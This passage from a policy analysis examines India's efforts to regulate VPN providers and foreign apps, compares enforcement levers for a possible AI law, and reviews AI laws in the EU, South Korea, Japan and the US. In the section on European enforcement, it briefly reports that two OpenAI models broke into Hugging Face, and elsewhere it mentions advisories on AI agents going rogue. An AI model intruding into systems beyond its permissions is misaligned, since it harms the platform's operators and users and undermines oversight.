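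The list does not include the websites a customer visits. But the directions separately require companies to keep 180 days of system logs, and CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* give VPN logs as an example. Many VPN customers often share one IP address, so a company needs a record of connections to tell which of them was using it at a given minute. Privacy-focused providers promise not to keep such a record.

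The FAQs exempt corporate VPNs, which employees use to reach their employer's network, and apply the customer-data duty only to companies that offer "Internet proxy like services" to the general public. But iTnews Asia's *Indian VPN log rule applies to corporates, apart from individuals* quoted CERT-In as saying that only in-house VPNs were exempt, not those a business buys from someone else. A small firm that rents its VPN therefore can't be sure whether the supplier has to keep its details. The FAQs can't settle this, because they state that they are not a legal document.

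The directions took effect in late June 2022. CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave VPN companies until 25 September to start validating names, addresses and contact numbers.

### Which registration Krishnan meant

The directions require VPN providers to "register the following accurate information" about their customers, where "register" means "record". They do not require the providers to register themselves.

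The closest thing to a registration system is the requirement to name a *point of contact*. Each company must send CERT-In the name, office address and phone number of a person who will handle CERT-In's requests. According to the FAQs, this applies even to companies with no physical presence in India. Neither of CERT-In's texts requires the person to live in India, although Conventus Law, a legal news site, described the duty as designating a contact "in India".

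Krishnan may instead have meant setting up an Indian company, which is the ordinary sense of "register in India". He did not name a registration system, but he was most likely describing the 2022 directions loosely, since they are the best-known VPN rules under his ministry. If so, the providers are breaching the directions by refusing to keep customer data, and MeitY would need a new law to create the registration duty he spoke of as if it existed.

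### How the providers left and kept their customers

ExpressVPN removed its Indian servers in June 2022 and called the directions "overreaching", according to Business Standard's *ExpressVPN removes India-based servers, says Centre's rules 'overreaching'*. TechRadar's *India weighs stricter VPN regulations to stop users from bypassing internet blocks* reported that NordVPN, Surfshark, Proton VPN and Hide.me also removed theirs.

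The VPN providers lost little by leaving India. Someone in Mumbai who wants to open a website that India blocks needs a server outside the country anyway. A customer who wants to appear to be in India, such as an emigrant watching Indian television, needs an Indian IP address, but the provider can assign one to a machine in another country. Vision IAS notes that the providers rerouted Indian traffic through Singapore.

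CERT-In's position is that none of this ended their duties. In its FAQs, it says the directions apply to "any entity whatsoever" in the matter of cyber incidents, and cites section 75 of the IT Act, which covers conduct abroad. Vatsa describes the duty more narrowly, as covering providers with servers in India. The difference hardly matters in practice, because if a company has no servers or staff in India, the police there have nothing to seize and nobody to arrest.

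The providers also said that compliance was technically impossible, according to a brief by ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore. That was true of the networks they had built to keep no records, but they could have rebuilt those networks. Their real difficulty was commercial, since many customers pay for a VPN because it keeps no records.

In July 2026 an unnamed senior official told The Indian Express that VPN companies "have simply refused to comply" and that the government therefore felt the need for a full law. But the directions already carried a penalty of up to a year in prison. A new Act with longer prison terms would fail in the same way unless it also gave the government some way to make companies that have left India comply.

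The evidence on how many Indians use VPNs is poor. India ranked among the top 20 countries for adoption in an index by AtlasVPN, itself a VPN company, according to The Star's *India's new VPN rules spark fresh fears over online privacy* (2022). Vatsa wrote in 2026 that adoption had grown even as the rules tightened. When the government temporarily blocked the messaging app Telegram in June 2026 over fears of exam fraud, Proton VPN reported that daily sign-ups from India rose by 120 per cent. The company has an interest in publicising that figure, and a jump during one block does little to show how many people kept using the service. The increase is still decent evidence that Indians knew how to get round a block and could do so within days.

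### Advisories, app removals and local bans

The government has since tried other ways to control VPNs. In January 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after a demand from the Home Ministry. The apps included Hide.me and 1.1.1.1, a popular app from the American company Cloudflare. People who already had the apps could keep using them.

MeitY then turned to advisories, and in December 2025 it told VPN companies to block websites that unlawfully exposed Indians' personal data. TechRadar's *India orders VPNs to block access to websites* described this as fundamentally at odds with how no-log services work. That overstates the conflict, because a VPN can block a listed site without recording who tried to visit it. But it would have to inspect where its customers' traffic was going, which many of them pay it not to do.

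A second advisory followed on 25 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued advisory*. It dealt with illegal betting and prediction markets, such as the American site Polymarket. In it, the ministry also told VPN companies to help authorised agencies verify identities and investigate offences, and warned that they could lose safe harbour if they failed in their duties, according to Mondaq (2026). Losing safe harbour is a weak threat to a company with no assets in India, which already has little to fear from an Indian judgment.

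MeitY's draft rule on compliance with advisories would matter a good deal to WhatsApp or Google, which have offices and revenue in India, but very little to a VPN company that has already refused to follow binding directions.

The VPN law that the government was planning in July might require operators to appoint compliance officers as well as have local offices. Local employees could go to prison if their company disobeyed. ExpressVPN's chief research officer, Pete Membrey, told TechRadar that the company would "evaluate when a proposal is published".

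The official said this law was needed because people were using VPNs to reach content the government had blocked. The 2022 directions require companies to record who their customers are, so that investigators can trace a customer after an incident, but they do not require VPN companies to block anything. Even if every company had obeyed, the directions could hardly have stopped people from reaching blocked content, though fear of being traced might have deterred some. Officials are therefore judging the directions partly by a purpose they were not written for.

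Local authorities have gone further and banned the use of VPNs. In November 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *За VPN теперь грозит тюрьма* that bans in parts of Kashmir applied to citizens, organisations, internet cafés and internet providers, and carried criminal liability. A ban on users is easier to enforce than a rule for providers because the police can reach the users. It is also much cruder because it prohibits legitimate uses, such as a nurse logging in to her hospital's records from home, along with fraud.

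Krishnan has acknowledged that enforcement is also technically hard. According to TechRadar, he told The Indian Express that separating legitimate VPN traffic from the rest was "tricky" and "an ongoing exercise". Internet providers can block the addresses of known VPN servers, but VPN companies can add new ones. Internet providers can also try to recognise VPN traffic by its form, but banks and software exporters use much the same encryption, so a filter strict enough to stop Proton might also cut off engineers from their clients' networks.

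On 4 December, an official of the National Commission for Protection of Child Rights said that VPNs also complicated proposals to ban children from social media, according to Hindustan Times' *VPNs complicate social media bans for children, favour 'co-regulation' framework* (2026).

### Tracing offenders and protecting users

Suppose a thief logs in to a pensioner's bank account at 10.42 pm and empties it. The bank's logs contain the IP address used for the login, and the police find that it belongs to a VPN company. If the company has kept the required records, it can look up who was using that address at 10.42 and give the police a name and phone number. Without those records, the police have to look for other evidence, such as where the money went.

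This is a serious reason to want records. CERT-In wrote in the directions that the information it needed was sometimes missing or not readily available. In May 2022, Lokmat Times (2022) reported industry experts' view that strict enforcement would bring several serious offences to light and so help ordinary users. The rule would be worth something even if it caught only careless thieves, because many thieves are careless. A careful one would sign up with a stolen identity or choose a VPN that ignores Indian law.

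It also has drawbacks for everyone else. The Star attributed the growth in VPN use partly to companies securing their networks for staff working from home, and partly to the government tightening its control of the internet to curb dissent. A reporter with a source inside a ministry has good reason not to want a company to store her name next to an IP address. CERT-In has responded that it will ask for data only case by case, and that only an officer of at least Deputy Secretary rank may demand logs. This offers some protection, but the officer works for the government and doesn't need a judge's approval. Records of verified names and addresses, kept for years after customers have left, are also a tempting target for thieves.

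The legal basis is also open to doubt. SFLC.in's *Comments on New CERT-In Direction* argued that CERT-In had overstepped its powers by issuing directions in the interest of sovereignty, public order and the prevention of incitement. Those grounds closely resemble the ones in section 69A, which covers blocking, whereas CERT-In's job is cyber security. The objection has some merit, but the directions also rely on the need to handle cyber incidents, which is clearly part of CERT-In's job, so a court might well uphold them on that ground.

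A better rule would require a VPN company to start keeping records on a particular account when a court orders it to. This would not help the pensioner, whose thief had already logged off, but it would help against repeat offenders without requiring records on other customers. Some providers might accept the rule, since they could still honestly promise those customers that they kept no records on them.

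### Three apps that could stop an e-rickshaw

On the same day, Krishnan described a more promising way to deal with foreign software. Kumar reported that the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps, BAT-BMS, Lossigy and Epoch-i-ion, from their stores. Officials had found that people were misusing the apps to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Viral videos showed e-rickshaws, small electric three-wheelers used as cheap taxis, disabled through a shutdown feature in BAT-BMS.

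The government needed only two American companies to cooperate, and both earn a lot of money in India and would rather not fight the government over a little-known battery app. It did not have to find the Chinese developers, serve papers on them or persuade a Chinese court to act.

Removal from the stores is a limited remedy, though, because it does not delete the app from phones that already have it, and Android users can install an app from a file without Google's store. If the batteries accept a shutdown command from a stranger's phone, the underlying fault is probably in the batteries, and another app could send the same command. A security standard for batteries would address that, and India could enforce it against the importers and vehicle makers who sell them there. A standard would also be better than removing the apps for drivers who used them to check their remaining charge.

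### Which levers would work on AI developers

MeitY has not explained how it would enforce an AI law. The table compares five ways of putting pressure on a foreign developer.

| Lever | Chatbot company with business in India | Free chatbot from a company with none | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local office | Strong | Weak, since the company can refuse to open one | Strong before release if the developer wants Indian business; useless afterwards |
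| App stores | Moderate, since the website still works | Moderate | Stops some apps built on the model, but not the model |
| Payments | Strong against paid services | None | None |
| Public procurement | Strong for sales to government | None | Works on the contractor that runs the model |
| Blocking | Moderate, since users can turn to VPNs | Moderate | Slows downloads, but does not affect existing copies |

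India would be in a stronger position with the leading AI companies than the VPN dispute suggests. Keeping customer records undermines the privacy that VPN companies sell, whereas AI developers can send test results to a regulator without changing their product. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and business customers in India, and would probably accept duties to test models and report incidents rather than give up the market. A duty to identify every user, or to hand over conversations without a court order, would be more like the VPN rules, and the companies might respond as the VPN providers did.

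A company willing to ignore a duty to keep data can also ignore a duty to open a local office, so the government would still need a way to punish companies with no office in India. The local-office rule mostly binds companies that would have opened one anyway. Prison terms for local staff would weaken the rule further, because an employee in Delhi cannot make a laboratory in San Francisco postpone a release, and every company would have a reason to employ as few people in India as possible. Fines based on Indian revenue would put pressure on the people who make such decisions.

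App stores can act quickly, as the battery apps suggest, but they control only one way of reaching a model. People can also use a chatbot in a browser, and businesses connect their own software directly to the developer's servers. Removing the app would inconvenience students who use it on their phones, but it would not affect a bank's customer service system built on the same model.

Blocking payments may be the most neglected way to enforce rules on providers abroad. In a 2025 Act on online gaming, Parliament barred banks from processing payments for online money games, and an AI law could do the same for a developer that defies a regulator's final order. Few businesses would switch to cryptocurrency to keep using a chatbot, because they need invoices and a lawful way to pay. A payment ban would not affect individuals on free plans. The law should reserve it for serious and repeated breaches,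 because it would be a harsh penalty for late paperwork.

The government can also impose conditions as a customer. Hindustan Times' *Meity revises 'Made in India' rules for govt IT hardware purchases* (2026) reported that in November MeitY revised its rules for buying computer hardware to reward suppliers that do research, design and chip manufacturing in India. It could similarly favour AI suppliers that provide test results, without waiting for an Act. The Reserve Bank's draft guidance would have a similar effect through banks' contracts with vendors. However, procurement rules cover only what the state buys, so they would not apply to a companion chatbot for teenagers.

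Blocking is the most powerful tool against an ordinary website, but it is poorly suited to enforcing an AI law. A developer's failure to submit a test report would rarely meet the grounds for blocking in section 69A, so Parliament would have to create a new power, with its own safeguards. Blocking would also hurt Indian firms that had built products on the developer's model, possibly more than it hurt the developer. As long as India cannot enforce its rules on VPN companies abroad, determined users could get round the block, as they did with Telegram.

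India's dependence on foreign technology weakens all these threats. In September Krishnan proposed a strategy of "Mutually Assured Disruption" to make the country less vulnerable to being denied technology while keeping its access to the best available, according to IANS's *India needs 'mutually assured disruption' strategy to counter tech denial* (2026). The government spent seven months trying to get Claude Mythos for CERT-In, so it is unlikely to expel the company that makes it for filing a report late. Developers know this, so small penalties that MeitY would actually impose may have more effect than the threat of a ban it would not carry out.

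### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures depend on the developer still controlling the model. But some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to copy. Users can then run the model without an account, payment or any connection to the developer. Blocking the website that hosts the weights would deter casual users, but one person with a VPN could download them and pass them round on a hard drive.

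CERT-In has already issued several advisories warning about AI agents going rogue and attackers using open-source agentic tools, according to *Jio, Airtel, Vi Asked To Strengthen Cyber Defence* (Aulakh, 2026).

An Indian law could still have some effect if it required developers to test their models before publishing them. A developer that publishes some models and sells others in India would have some reason to comply, because it has Indian business to lose. India would have more influence if other large markets required the same tests. A developer with no Indian business could ignore the requirement as easily as ExpressVPN ignored CERT-In.

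Once a model has been released, the law would have to focus on whoever runs it in India. A hospital that uses a downloaded model to read scans has an address, staff and a licence to protect, and regulators can fairly ask it to test the model first. Large models also need expensive computers, which many users rent. The 2022 directions already require cloud companies and data centres to keep the same customer details as VPN companies, so there should be a record of the name of anyone who runs a large model on rented machines in India. Investigators could use that record to trace an attack without any new legal requirement to collect data.

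Even this does not cover small models, because they run on a laptop. If someone uses one at home to clone a politician's voice, no company is involved at that point. The police can charge him under the criminal code if they find him, but they may not be able to find him if he posted the recording through a VPN that keeps no logs.

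## Would an AI law hold back innovation? What other countries show

Any duty that India enforces will cost somebody money. Krishnan's condition for an AI law is that it not stifle innovation. He could mean that it must not reduce the number of Indian start-ups that survive, drive foreign investors elsewhere, or lead foreign developers to keep their newest models out of India. Each of these losses would come from a different duty.

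Start-ups suffer most from costs that do not shrink with the size of the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compulsory risk assessment costs ₹50 lakh (5 million rupees). That is a quarter of yearly revenue for a start-up earning ₹2 crore, but only 0.01 per cent for a company earning ₹5,000 crore. Requiring a permit is worse, because a start-up with six months of cash may not survive a long wait for approval. Labels cost most companies little once they have built them into their software.

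Large foreign developers can afford to comply with almost any paperwork requirement. They would withhold a model from India only if a legal requirement made the product worse, delayed its launch for months or exposed them to penalties larger than the Indian market was worth.

The finance ministry's Economic Survey 2025-26 notes that a few large firms dominate the training of advanced models and export restrictions on the best processors make it harder for India to catch up. A legal obligation on frontier models would therefore affect Indian companies mainly through higher prices, if developers passed the cost on to their customers.

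### Four approaches in late 2026

The table has two rows for the United States, which has no general federal AI law. California's is one of several state laws.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main duties | Maximum penalty | How far it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Bans on some uses; tests and records for high-risk systems; labels; documentation of general-purpose models | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Most duties in force, but not those for high-risk systems |
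| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or offer services built on it, including foreign ones | Labels; risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI; safety duties for the largest models | 30 million won (about US$20,000) | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Mainly the government; companies must try to cooperate | A national AI plan; official inquiries into harmful uses | None | Fully in force since September 2025 |
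| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models, with most duties limited to those earning over US$500 million a year | Published safety plans; reports of serious incidents | US$1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies that agree to it | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | None | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The EU's heaviest duties fall on *high-risk* systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides on loans. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a July amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027. AI that falls under existing product-safety laws has until 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A high-risk system already on the market in December 2027 will mostly escape the duties unless its maker substantially modifies it. This gives companies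 a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

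Europe has few people to enforce its AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By March, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

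South Korea's Act regulates by risk, as the EU's does, but its fines are very small. Large foreign companies, such as those whose services have at least a million Korean users a day, must appoint a representative in the country. A fine of US$20,000 would not deter such a company, though an official finding against it might hurt its reputation. A Korean start-up has more reason to worry about the cost of complying than about the fine.

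Japan has a Cabinet-level office that monitors how people use AI, but leaves companies largely free to develop it, according to The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead*. The government can investigate a harmful use and advise the company responsible, but the Act sets no fine for ignoring the advice.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. The Federal also reported that it prohibited states from passing further AI laws, but only Congress or the courts can override a state law. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to the accord's December deadline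 for auditors, but none of them is a start-up.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody knows what the EU's high-risk duties cost in practice, because no company has yet had to meet them. The best-known figures are forecasts from 2021. In a study for the Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000 for a system that took €170,000 to develop, or 17 per cent of the development cost. A company with no quality management system (set procedures for checking its own work) would have to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to create one.

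That second cost is the main danger for small companies, because it is about the same for a firm with one product as for a firm with ten. Indian engineers and lawyers charge less than European ones, but Indian start-ups also earn less, so the percentage is probably a better guide for India than the amount in euros. It is still a high estimate for a careful company, because it is calculated for a developer that was doing none of the required work already.

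The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, used the 17 per cent to forecast that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that this treated all AI spending as high-risk, although the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of systems to be high-risk. If a tenth of the spending were high-risk, the same method would give about €3 billion. The smaller figure fits the law much better, but neither forecast is fully independent, since the Commission was promoting the law when it paid for the original study.

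Economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied how an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected venture capital investment. They compared deals in the EU with those in the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. In a 2018 working paper, they estimated that it cut the number of deals in EU technology companies by about 18 per cent in the first months. They later found a larger effect where the investor and the company were in different countries. This finding matters for India because its start-ups rely heavily on foreign venture capital.

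Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and some probably deserved to go because they misused people's data. The fall in new apps is more concerning, because some of the apps that were never released might have become popular.

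These studies are good evidence that a broad law can hurt small technology companies. They are much weaker evidence about a narrow AI law, because the GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles personal data. They also don't measure the harm the GDPR prevented.

Delayed launches are easier to observe, but campaigners often blame the wrong law for them. Meta paused the EU launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts. It released the assistant there in March 2025. Apple held back AI features in the EU in 2024 because of the bloc's competition rules for large platforms. Neither delay resulted from the AI Act. Even without an Indian AI law, Indians lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model when the American export order of June 2026 led the company to switch it off.

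The evidence from lobby groups is weaker. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, a trade group for app developers, reported members' concerns that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. In South Korea, a start-up association surveyed 101 AI companies shortly before the law took effect and found that only about 2 per cent had a plan for complying. That shows poor preparation, but it does not show what compliance costs, and the law could not have harmed them much before it took effect. The Korean and Californian laws are still too new to judge their effect on investment. Japan's law may never have a measurable effect, because it requires so little of companies.

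### Whether clear duties help companies

Supporters of regulation argue that clear rules help business, because a company that knows its duties can plan a product and show customers that it is safe. The European Commission says its new labelling rules give businesses "clearer obligations and a practical way to show compliance". More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed the code of practice that explains how to follow the rules. The number of signatories suggests they find the code bearable, but it does not show that signing has won them any customers.

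The high-risk duties have so far had the opposite effect. European Union legislators admitted in the preamble to the July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". This is better evidence than a lobby's complaint, because the legislators had no wish to make their own law look bad. It supports both sides of the argument, since the duties were more burdensome than planned, but part of the reason was that companies did not yet have the instructions for meeting them.

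The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore already spent money that slower competitors could keep for another 16 months. European legislators also weakened a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, because it was an extra burden on smaller companies in particular. Companies must now take measures to support staff training in AI. When such changes are repeated, companies learn to wait before complying.

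India's present law is also uncertain. A developer there can't be sure whether a chatbot has safe harbour or whether its training infringes copyright. An Act that answered those two questions would help start-ups, which can't afford to litigate them. But requiring "appropriate" safety measures and leaving the details to later rules would repeat Europe's mistake.

Little direct evidence supports the argument about trust. Indians have taken up chatbots in huge numbers without an AI law, so mistrust cannot be holding back consumers very much. Hospitals and banks may be different, since they answer for a system's mistakes and would value proof that somebody had tested it. Ashish Tulsankar, a Mumbai entrepreneur, told The Federal that many smaller organisations lack the people or money for AI governance and do not take it on "until something forces them to". He is probably right, which is a reason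 to doubt that voluntary codes would work and to keep the cost of any compulsory duties low.

### India's talks with Europe and the United States

Krishnan said in July that India had exchanged notes on AI regulation with the EU and Pax Silica, but he did not describe what was in them. Public documents show that India had made promises to the American side and had a looser arrangement with the EU.

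India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, and Krishnan was one of the signatories, according to Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026). In an accompanying joint statement, India and the US pledged to support "pro-innovation regulatory approaches". NDTV's *India, US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order* reported that they also planned to ease the flow of venture capital and cooperate on access to advanced processors. In June, India was among 35 countries that endorsed a similar approach at a Pax Silica summit in Washington, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026).

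These statements do not rule out an AI law. "Pro-innovation" has no agreed meaning, and Krishnan could describe a short law on dangerous models that way. But an American company that disliked an Indian bill could quote the pledge against it, and American officials might listen. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had argued for sector-specific rules at the AI summit in New Delhi, the technology news site MeriTalk reported. The summit's declaration also stressed voluntary, industry-led measures.

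In June, Krishnan's main request on India's behalf was for assurances that the United States would not suddenly cut off models that Indian services had come to depend on, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* that Indian officials said afterwards that Washington had pledged continued access. American restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force, so the pledge had little immediate value. It might be worth more in a later dispute, but India would be unwise to rely on it.

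The talks with Europe are more regular and less binding. Prasada co-chaired a meeting of the India-EU Trade and Technology Council in Brussels on 15 July, according to the *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations* (2026) from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The two sides agreed to keep exchanging best practices on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU-India adopted a joint statement following Trade and Technology Council third meeting* (2026). IANS reported four days later that the government did not intend to copy either the EU's comprehensive Act or the light approach the United States first adopted.

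India also has a reason to watch Europe's rules because of trade. The AI Act covers foreign companies that supply AI systems to Europe or whose systems produce output used there, so an Indian firm that screens job applicants for a German client will have to meet the high-risk duties when they take effect. If Indian law required different tests, the firm would have to pay for both sets. If India accepted the European tests, the firm would pay little extra, but a start-up that sold only in India would have to pay the full cost of testing for the first time.

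### What India could borrow

India could easily adopt Europe's limits on fines for small companies. Europe caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that broke its labelling duties could be fined at most 3 per cent of turnover, or €60,000, instead of €15 million. The lower cap protects small companies from ruinous fines but doesn't reduce the cost of complying, so India would also need short forms and free testing tools.

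California's approach suits India, which mostly uses models built elsewhere. Its revenue threshold would exempt almost every Indian company. Large developers could, at little extra cost, give India the safety plans they publish for California and the reports from the auditors they have agreed to hire. They would have little reason to leave India. OpenAI's chief executive has called it the company's second-largest market, and though many users there pay nothing, developers want them as future customers.

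Indian start-ups could even gain from one of Europe's rules on general-purpose models. Providers must give certain information to companies that build products on their models, and those companies can complain to the AI Office if they don't get it. An Indian clinic or software firm usually has too little bargaining power to demand this information in a contract. Having it would let the firm learn a model's known weaknesses without paying for all the tests itself.

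The EU has also begun to deal with overlapping rules. Under the July amendment, the Commission can limit the AI Act's duties where a product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. India could use a similar clause to spare banks from repeating the Reserve Bank's tests.

A narrow ban can also take effect much faster than a general system of risk ratings. The July amendment banned AI systems made to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images because their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment took effect, whereas the first high-risk duties will apply more than three years after the original Act. A similar ban in India would have given MeitY a clearer case against X over Grok without adding costs for a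 start-up that makes accounting software.

The full European system for high-risk AI would be a poor fit for India for now. It depends on technical standards that even the EU has struggled to finish, and on authorities that many EU members were slow to set up. MeitY's reported plan for a risk framework covering every new AI service could be even harder on start-ups, because the EU limits its heaviest duties to listed uses. The Economic Survey 2025-26 suggested registering AI products so that the government could track how fast companies were adopting them. A one-page online form would do little harm, but registration would become a permit if officials could delay a launch by questioning the form. A survey of companies would give the government much the same information without that risk.
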